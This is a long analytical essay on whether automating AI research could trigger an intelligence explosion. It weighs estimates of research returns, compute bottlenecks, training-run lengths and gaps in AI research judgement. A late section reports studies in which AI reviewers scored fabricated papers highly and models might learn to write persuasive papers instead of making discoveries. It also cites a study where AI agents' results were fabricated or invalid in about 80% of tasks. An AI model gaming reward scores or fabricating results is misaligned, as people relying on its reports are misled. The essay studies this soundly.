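*the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on LessWrong, describes r as the number of times output doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. With this formula, people can estimate r before AI automates any research, if they assume that AI researchers will run into the same difficulties as human ones.

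Chan and colleagues rely on 2025 estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. If those values held after full automation and nothing else interfered, the loop would accelerate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) likewise concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

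Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A would take 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that progress would be more than ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. With the same exponents but the slower starting rate in the table above, reaching that speed would take 2.1 years.

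These estimates are very uncertain, and only one of their 90% credible intervals lies entirely above 1. The intervals, which should each have a 90% chance of containing the true value of r, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21.

Ho and Whitfill also had no direct measure of research effort, so they counted how many people had published papers in each subfield. This treats a student with one paper as equal to the leader of a major project, and it leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful. If the number of people left out grew at a different rate from the number counted, the estimate of r will be wrong.

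The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would surely duplicate one another's work. Ord's version of the model limits λ to 1 for this reason. The value is probably so high because computing power was growing rapidly at the same time, and the calculation attributed some of the progress from the extra chips to researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

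However, most estimates of r may be too low because they consider only pre-training and miss gains from post-training and better scaffolding. They also generally measure how efficiently companies *train* models, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently the models *run*. Nobody knows whether returns to research are similar for both.

### Thorstad's objection to Chalmers and Bostrom

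Before anyone tried to measure r for AI, philosophers had argued about whether it was reasonable to expect this kind of growth. Chalmers supported his argument with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he noted that fairly small differences in ability between people can make an enormous difference to what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, which an average person would not have done.

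In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work on itself, optimisation power grows along with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the AI's intelligence grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, it grows even faster. Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low at the critical time. For example, a single missing insight might have been holding the system back.

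David Thorstad replies that neither argument justifies expecting growth to continue for long. Comparing Turing with an average person covers a tiny range of abilities and is no evidence about the hundredth generation of machines. Finding a missing insight might produce one large jump, after which progress could slow again. He also argues that ideas usually become harder to find. For example, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

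Thorstad is right that Chalmers and Bostrom offer thin evidence for sustained growth, but his best-known example doesn't show that r is below 1. Chips did become much harder to improve, but over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes r about 5. If better chips had supplied the research labour, progress would have accelerated. This r isn't directly comparable with those for AI, because Bloom and his colleagues measured effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people. The same study supports Thorstad in other areas, since it implies an r of only about a third for the US economy as a whole.

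Bostrom and Thorstad can both be right, because they measure difficulty differently. If β is 0.5, each gain of a fixed *percentage* in software takes more effort than the last, so ideas are getting harder to find, but each gain of a fixed *amount* takes less, so recalcitrance is falling. To argue against an explosion, a critic therefore has to show that ideas get harder to find and that the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce.

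Another objection is that even large gains in computing power or software might add little intelligence. Thorstad observes that computers have needed exponentially more processing power to make steady progress at games such as chess. A post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, similarly disputes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It argues that if designing machines is like chess, and the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence will grow only slightly faster than linearly.

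Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this objection. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above another has odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead gives 100 to 1. So steady progress in Elo points is exponential progress in the odds of winning, and neither scale is the correct one for intelligence. The loop depends on how much faster a better AI researcher can produce the next one, which chess ratings don't measure.

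### How strong is the loop today?

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r matter most if AI takes over research completely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop could already sustain its own acceleration while people still do much of the work. They use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. They test a weaker condition, *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power. A software-driven intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it, would need at least self-sustaining acceleration.

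In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic progress

The loop sustains acceleration if this product is greater than 1. They use 1 for the return to research, which plays the same role as r, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last number, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so gaining one ECI point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. The loop therefore sustains acceleration only if each point also increases research effort by more than about 15%.

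The middle number is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at about 9% per point, so the strength of the loop is

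1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

That is slightly below the threshold of 1. To reach 1, the engineers' productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and people's labour is only one of the inputs to research. They also think each additional point is now worth more than it used to be, so the loop may be getting stronger. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun but could begin in the near future.

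The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In September 2026 he calculated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, and accepts that it is already superhuman in some areas where a machine can check the results. But he thinks diminishing returns would persist even if AI did all the research, and that runaway progress would probably need a major conceptual breakthrough.

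Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also questions whether a huge workforce would be very useful. He argues that running many agents side by side lets them solve more problems in the same time but does much less to help them solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems often shrink quickly and may stop altogether. In the formula, this would mean a low λ. If β were 0.5 and λ were 0.4 instead of 1, r would fall from 2 to 0.8, and progress would slow down.

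Naam says there are fewer experiments on large groups of agents than he would like, and he extrapolates from those experiments to as many as a billion agents. His opponents have a similar problem, because economists have tested the growth formula mainly in industries that grew by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not work for an extremely large workforce, partly because researchers have to solve some problems one after another.

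The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also consider an intelligence explosion unlikely. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They use an economic model of recursive self-improvement to estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence against an explosion, but as with Moore's law, it doesn't show whether r is below 1. Every row in the table of examples assumes that ideas get harder to find, including the one in which progress becomes ten times faster in 1.6 years.

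### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of what to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of how fast algorithms improve. They range from 1.5-fold a year, for pre-training small models, through 2.5-fold for pre-training the largest ones, to tenfold for everything that goes into a model. Estimates of how fast the staff of leading AI companies has grown range from twofold to threefold a year. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives very different values of r:

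| Yearly improvement in algorithms | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

So people can reach opposite conclusions from published figures alone. Someone who studies only pre-training will tend to find a lower r than someone who includes post-training. Research effort is just as hard to measure, because the number of authors, the number of employees and the amount of spending grow at different rates. Spending-based measures, like the one Garicano and Imas use, also include chips, which a count of authors leaves out.

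It is also unclear how much AI helps researchers today. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. If those lower figures applied to the same 16 ECI points, the loop would have to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself, which overlaps with Naam's range. With the fourfold figure, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Both the METR and Anthropic figures come from asking people how much AI helps them, which is not a reliable way to measure productivity.

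The estimates also describe different situations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the effect of a slight improvement in AI while people are still essential, whereas Chan and colleagues assume that AI has replaced them. If people do half the work and can't go any faster, even infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. That limit disappears once AI does everything. The loop could be too weak to cause an explosion today but strong enough after full automation, even if r never changed. Naam disagrees with Chan and colleagues about the later stage too, so waiting for full automation would not by itself resolve their dispute.

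To get better data, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how many technical advances come from AI. Ord wants companies to report their generation times. Until companies publish these figures, the evidence supports neither Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen nor the claim that diminishing returns rule one out. The best estimates of r after full automation are somewhat above 1, but their errors are large enough that the true value could be below 1. These calculations don't depend on whether AI thinks like a person.

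### Faster progress at what?

Human-like breadth matters more for the effects of an intelligence explosion than for starting one. Cunningham and colleagues build a version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle into their model. They distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms and might include much of mathematics and programming, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into research, so the broad ones could advance much more slowly, perhaps for lack of good training data.

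Ord reaches a similar conclusion by imagining an AI with unlimited computing power. Such an AI could solve many more problems, but today's methods might still not teach it to do well at work that no program can score. Even if the software loop ran as far as it could go, the resulting AI might not surpass people at everything.

The loop might also stall after a brief period of fast progress, because AI may be especially good at improving parts of the process that are already close to their limit. For example, if code uses a chip at 50% efficiency, research on that code can make it at most twice as fast.

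But narrow progress might lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system working only to raise its scores on research benchmarks could discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and updates its own weights while in use. That would give AI two of the human abilities it most obviously lacks today.

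## Could a shortage of computing power or slow experiments stop the loop?

Suppose an AI company could hire a million copies of its best human researcher. They would soon have more ideas than they could test. Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it, which takes chips, so most of the researchers would spend their time waiting for chips. AI researchers would make the wait longer, because they need chips to run on as well. The shortage of chips would therefore remain an obstacle even if AI were perfectly human-like.

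The growth formula in the previous section assumes that progress depends only on the amount of research labour. In practice, a company also has to divide its chips among running AI researchers, running experiments and training the next model. Cunningham and colleagues treat a shortage of chips for any of these uses as a separate way the loop could weaken. Most of the debate is about experiments, and it is far from settled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models only the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves shortages of computing power for experiments and training to future research.

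### How well researchers can replace chips

Researchers can make up for a lack of chips to some extent, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or trying an idea on a tiny model first. Economists describe trade-offs like this with a formula called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it to combine research compute K and research labour L into a single quantity, research effort F:

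F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, and σ (sigma) measures how well labour can replace compute. If σ is 0, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Economists call the two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Suppose compute stays fixed at 1, both weights are one half, and labour rises from 1 to 10. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so

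F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

With still more labour, the second term shrinks towards zero, and F gets closer to 1/0.5 = 2 but can never pass it. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half, so

F = (0.5 + 0.5 · √10)² ≈ 4.3

and F has no ceiling. The last column of the table gives the condition for runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips, where r is the returns to research effort.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour | Progress can run away if |
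|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | ideas get *easier* to find |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling | r is above 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling | r is above 1 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the top row fairly implausible. If ideas got easier to find as software improved, a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI.

But a ceiling on effort can be high enough to allow a brief explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, as in one of the earlier examples, and software starts out improving threefold a year, a 30-fold speed-up would bring two years of progress in about six weeks. After that, effort could not grow any further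 while ideas kept getting harder to find, so the pace would fall back to its starting level in less than two years, by which time software would be about 900 times better.

Unlimited labour is an extreme assumption. With equal weights and the same σ, a thousandfold increase in labour would speed up progress only about tenfold. Still, whether the ceiling is 2 or 30 matters much more than whether there is one.

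### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that time. A company trying to keep its costs down will then use more compute per employee, especially if compute can easily replace labour. In the formula, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises compute per employee by σ%. So they compared compute per employee with relative prices across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

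This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. But the calculation treats all compute as equally useful, however large the company's best model is. Researchers improving a very large model may need to experiment on models of nearly the same size. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its main models. In this version σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

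The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As compute got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew, which suggests that compute is a good substitute for labor. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment close to their size rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending from wages to experiments, so experiments are probably hard to replace with labor.

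There are good reasons to doubt both estimates. Accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. Whitfill and Wu also found that pricing compute differently lowered the 2.58 estimate to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

The estimate for near-frontier experiments depends on even weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong because of it.

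One reply to this objection is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency let a company run twice as many useful experiments and twice as many AI researchers, research effort would double whatever the value of σ, and progress would accelerate whenever r was above 1. But the company would also use the better software to train a more powerful main model. If each experiment had to grow in proportion to that model, the company could run no more of them than before. Based on limited data, Chan and colleagues think that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do.

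### Small experiments and large models

Researchers already use small models to predict how large ones will perform. They train a series of models of increasing size, plot each model's error against the computing power used to train it, and extend the curve. Chan and colleagues note that this works even from very small scales. If experiments that use a thousandth of a frontier run's compute are informative enough, researchers can run a thousand of them with the compute for one frontier run.

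However, Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It lets each researcher run more experiments, but the number of experiments still can't grow with the number of researchers. AI would escape this limit only if it kept getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller experiments.

Some of the most valuable ideas may also look unimpressive in small experiments. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly improves performance when there is a lot of computing power for training but helps relatively little when there isn't. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports research by his team at the University of Chicago suggesting that this is a general pattern. Roughly, they found that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and validate. If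 that is right, a million AI researchers with little computing power would mostly discover minor improvements.

Other kinds of progress need less compute. A programmer who speeds up a piece of training code can check, without training a frontier model, that it still gives the same results. Researchers may also find approaches that rely less on large experiments. It is unclear how much of the progress in an intelligence explosion could come from work like this.

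### Epoch AI's call for experiments

The central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 come from Ho and Whitfill's (2025) Epoch AI post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, whose main message is that such estimates are not good enough. Ho and Whitfill show how much depends on the treatment of compute. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be multiplied by the weight of labour in research. They estimate from companies' spending that labour has about one third of the weight and compute two thirds. That cuts the central values to between 0.4 and 0.6, all too low for an explosion.

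They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Measured as continuous yearly rates, its compute grew at about 1.3, its staff at 0.85 and the efficiency of algorithms at 1.1, which gives

r = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate is just below 1 even before the correction for scarce compute. But it leaves out research by people outside the company, such as academics. Ho and Whitfill think this outside research probably grew more slowly, in which case the true value would be higher.

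Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers should run experiments because further analysis of existing data won't settle much. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each team improves the software. The budgets need to be random because companies with more chips may also attract better researchers, so comparing companies can't separate the effect of compute from that of talent. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. Finally, they want to know how much of past software progress came from better data, because an explosion would be less likely if most of it did.

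The most informative experiments may be impractical. Testing whether an algorithm still helps at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a frontier model, and very few organisations have that much.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, is more pessimistic. It argues that experiments in the next year or two would involve AI that can't yet do all the research. Returns might fade in such a test even if they wouldn't after full automation. This is a serious problem for experiments that use today's AI agents as researchers. It matters less for testing whether an algorithm works at a larger scale, since the answer doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI invented it.

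### How long a training run takes

More chips would not remove every delay. Chan and colleagues say a frontier training run can take three months or more. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

This growth will probably stop for economic reasons. A company that wants a new model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better algorithms and chips. If algorithms and chips together improve at a rate g, then a run of length T is worth an amount proportional to

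T · e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that a given sum buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months. Epoch expects the longest runs to reach that length in about 2027, but it could happen anytime from 2025 to 2029.

The same formula suggests that training runs would get shorter in an intelligence explosion. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, g would be about 11.3 and the best length would be about a month. Runs are long today partly because algorithms improve slowly enough that a company gains relatively little by waiting for better ones. But a one-month run on the same chips would use only an eighth as much computation, so algorithms would have to improve quickly enough to make up for that.

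The shorter the time between generations of AI, which Ord calls the generation time, the less each generation has to improve on the last to sustain a given rate of progress. If each generation took three months to train, there could be only four in a year, and each would have to be about 16 times as efficient as the last for software to improve ten times as fast as it does now. If a company could update its AI every two weeks, an improvement of about 1.5 times per update would be enough.

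A company can shorten it by giving the same model more rounds of post-training, each adding new skills, instead of repeating the long pre-training stage. Nobody knows how much a company could improve a model this way before needing a new one.

More efficient training could also ease a shortage of computing power. AI has already helped a little with this. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Forethought argues that further gains could keep shortening experiments and training runs, so progress could keep accelerating.

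But frontier training runs became longer over the same period, because companies used the savings to train more powerful models. More efficient training shortens the loop only if a company uses some of the savings to finish training sooner.

### Adding chips to the loop

In the calculations so far, the supply of chips has been fixed. If AI helped people design and manufacture chips, K would grow too. In the example with a σ of 0.5, doubling compute would raise the ceiling on research effort from 2 to 4, if the company used the new chips for experiments and not just for a larger main model.

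Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two feedback loops. In the first, advances in one field of research make work in other fields more productive. For example, better software could help engineers design chips, and better chips would then support more software research. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in the model if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Software research that couldn't cause an explosion on its own could therefore still set one off with help from the rest of the economy.

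In one simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, software research was fully automated and AI did 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

A combined loop would still run much more slowly than one based on software alone, because new chips need factories, and data centres need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between deciding to expand and having the chips ready. On current trends, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power by around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

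AI might shorten some of these delays by planning construction better or controlling robots. But Ord's argument about generation times applies strongly here, because infinite growth would require the time needed to build and equip a factory to shrink towards zero. More realistically, new chips might let progress speed up again after the software loop had run short of computing power. That would take years, and people outside the AI companies could watch the factories and power stations being built.

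## Could the abilities that AI still lacks stop the loop?

Even with enough chips and short training runs, the loop would not keep going if AI could do only part of the research, because progress would depend on people doing the rest. Current systems are so uneven that one missing ability could hold up an AI that is excellent at everything else.

### The slowest part sets the pace

Suppose AI does a share s of the work k times faster than people, who do the rest at their usual speed. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − s) + s/k years, so research as a whole speeds up by

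1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work 50 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.018), or about 8.5. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 10, because people would still need a tenth of the original time to do their part. Making the AI 100 times faster than people instead of 50 raises the speed-up only from 8.5 to 9.2. If the AI stays 50 times faster but also does half of the remaining human work, the speed-up rises to 14.5.

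| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI is 50 times faster | Speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |
| 100% | 50 | No limit |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a single automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work as a human one. In a passage quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, he reasons that today's AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and doesn't stop for nights and weekends.

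The share s is easy to overestimate because AI can seem to be doing all the work when a person still has to check it. If a person needs 20 minutes to check something that would have taken them two hours to do, AI can make them at most six times as productive. However, the formula assumes that AI can't make up for a missing ability by doing more of what it is good at. A thousand cheap experiments might sometimes replace one that a person chose well.

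The share of research that AI can do can also rise over time, and faster research would help raise it. A reader commenting on Nathan Lambert's 2025 essay on Interconnects explains how the *AI 2027* forecast uses this idea. In the forecast, AI that can do all the programming speeds up research fivefold. Without that help, people would need about five more years to build AI that can do the rest of the research too, but with it they need only one. The reader expects only a threefold speed-up, which would make it 20 months. In this scenario, the missing abilities delay an explosion but don't prevent it.

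The result depends heavily on the assumed five years. If people would need 50 years to develop the last abilities, even a fivefold speed-up would still leave them a decade away. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

### Choosing what to work on

Research judgement is the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In his 2025 essay, Lambert argued that AI was heading towards rapid trial and error on narrow signals, such as a model's prediction error or its score on a test. He thought this would make models a bit better but not produce ideas like training GPT-3 or scaling up reinforcement learning. Some useful results also come from luck, as when his team found that a small set of examples meant to teach a model to follow instructions also made it better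 at mathematics.

Lambert still held this view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026). He predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier, without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Good ideas would then matter more than good programming.

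Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The researchers who wrote each paper had spent months on its question, and they graded the agent's answer as they would any conference submission.

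The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to run the model, rented chips for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents handled the engineering well, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken software and used hundreds of hours of chip time on experiments. Their first hypotheses also resembled the original authors' hypotheses.

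The agents struggled to decide what to do with those hypotheses. Each began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the test failed, and repeated this until it ended up with its least interesting idea. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

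The agents also had warning that their papers were poor. Another copy of the model reviewed the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again with a different approach. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

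Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had already chosen their own approach to the question. But the result doesn't seem specific to one model, because Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the study is better evidence of which abilities lag than of how far they lag now.

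Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research, as opposed to raising a well-defined score. That share is close to 1 − s. If AI can't do open-ended research, and it takes up a fifth of researchers' time, research can speed up at most fivefold, while the limit is fiftyfold if it takes up a fiftieth.

AI does much better when someone else has chosen the question and the way to score answers. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are a team of AI agents that work in parallel on the safety problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. A program could score each attempt by measuring how well the strong model performed after training. The agents did better than people in a limited comparison, according to a survey of the field by Kirgis and colleagues. This is evidence that AI can find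 new methods, but not that it can choose which problems to work on.

According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems sometimes judge more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. Anyone who could do this reliably would waste far fewer experiments. But the findings apply only to some situations, and predicting whether a proposed idea will work is easier than coming up with a good one.

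*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question (2026)* describes an agent that had to find its own research question. People gave it only one or two sentences describing a research area, and it took the project from there to a finished paper. AI reviewers rated the five papers it produced as good enough, or nearly so, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had compared these ratings with human decisions, so they might have been too generous or too harsh.

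AI also has gaps in engineering. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues reported that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers could complete in hours or days. Bugs in AI research can be hard to notice because the program often runs normally but produces a slightly worse model. To find one, a researcher may have to suspect that a result is wrong without seeing an error message.

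### Results that are slow to check

AI might lack judgement partly because nobody can quickly score judgement. A program can verify a mathematical proof that no person has yet followed, but there is no such program for checking whether a research agenda is promising. In November 2026, for example, an Anthropic employee announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that the proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, other people confirmed fairly quickly that the program accepted the proof, while leading mathematicians were only starting to understand it.

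The nearest substitute is peer review, and an AI has passed it. The AI Scientist-v2, built by the company Sakana AI, generates research ideas, runs experiments on them and writes up the results. It tries many versions of an experiment and builds further versions from the promising ones. In 2025, its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference, where the reviewers did not know who had written each paper. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

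This shows that an AI can take a small project from idea to paper, but peer review is a noisy test of quality. Kirgis and colleagues describe how NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Because generating papers is cheap, a developer can also submit many and announce only the successes. Sakana's figure of one success in three is more informative because it includes the failures, but three papers are too few to tell us much about how reliable the system is.

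A good AI reviewer would be more useful than a noisy human one, because a company could use its scores for reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues think such a reviewer could lead to quick progress. Their own AI reviewers correctly rejected both papers in the experiment, but both were bad, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewers would have accepted a good one.

AI reviewers' scores may also not stay useful during training. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery? (2026)* describes tests in which AI reviewers gave fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance. In other tests, rewriting a paper in more persuasive language changed its score even though the findings stayed the same. A model trained on such scores might therefore learn to write convincing papers instead of making discoveries. *Into the Unknown (2026)* cites a study in which AI agents' results were fabricated or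 invalid in roughly 80% of tasks. But Kirgis and colleagues found no such deception by their agents, which reported their failures openly.

Even people sometimes take a long time to tell whether an idea is right. The introduction to *Terence Tao*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the mathematician, gives the example of Copernicus, who was right that the planets go round the sun but gave them circular orbits. A better theory can make worse predictions at first, so an automated researcher rewarded for accuracy might have rejected his model. Decades passed before Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, which made the predictions much better.

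AI has had similar delays. Researchers proposed neural networks in the middle of the twentieth century, but they became the dominant approach only in the 2010s, when researchers had enough data and computing power to train large ones. For most of that time, a program that compared methods by their test scores would have chosen other methods. An AI company doesn't need every idea to produce results within a week, but a loop that selected only for quick gains could miss the next change of this kind.

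### Experience from outside the laboratory

An AI might also lack judgement because it has seen too few examples of people using it. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, told Transformer in July 2026 that the need for data would definitely slow an intelligence explosion. He argues that AI research consists of many skills that take experience to learn, including designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of the knowledge involved exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet, so even an AI that learned more efficiently would lack the data it needs.

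Reed imagines collecting such data by having every employee of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC wear a camera, describe their work aloud and answer the AI's questions. He thinks it would take months to gather enough to begin, that the first attempt wouldn't work, and that engineers would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Delays like these could add several years to the whole process.

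Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, has already run into a smaller version of the problem. It builds practice environments in which AI models learn by reinforcement learning. To train models to resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, the company needs experts who can invent realistic attacks. McIntyre says the supply of these experts is limited, and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

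Forethought's Tom Davidson expects money and better learning methods to overcome this. AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and by some guesses around 20% of computing power is used to generate data. He also expects AI to learn efficiently enough to need only a little human data in each new field.

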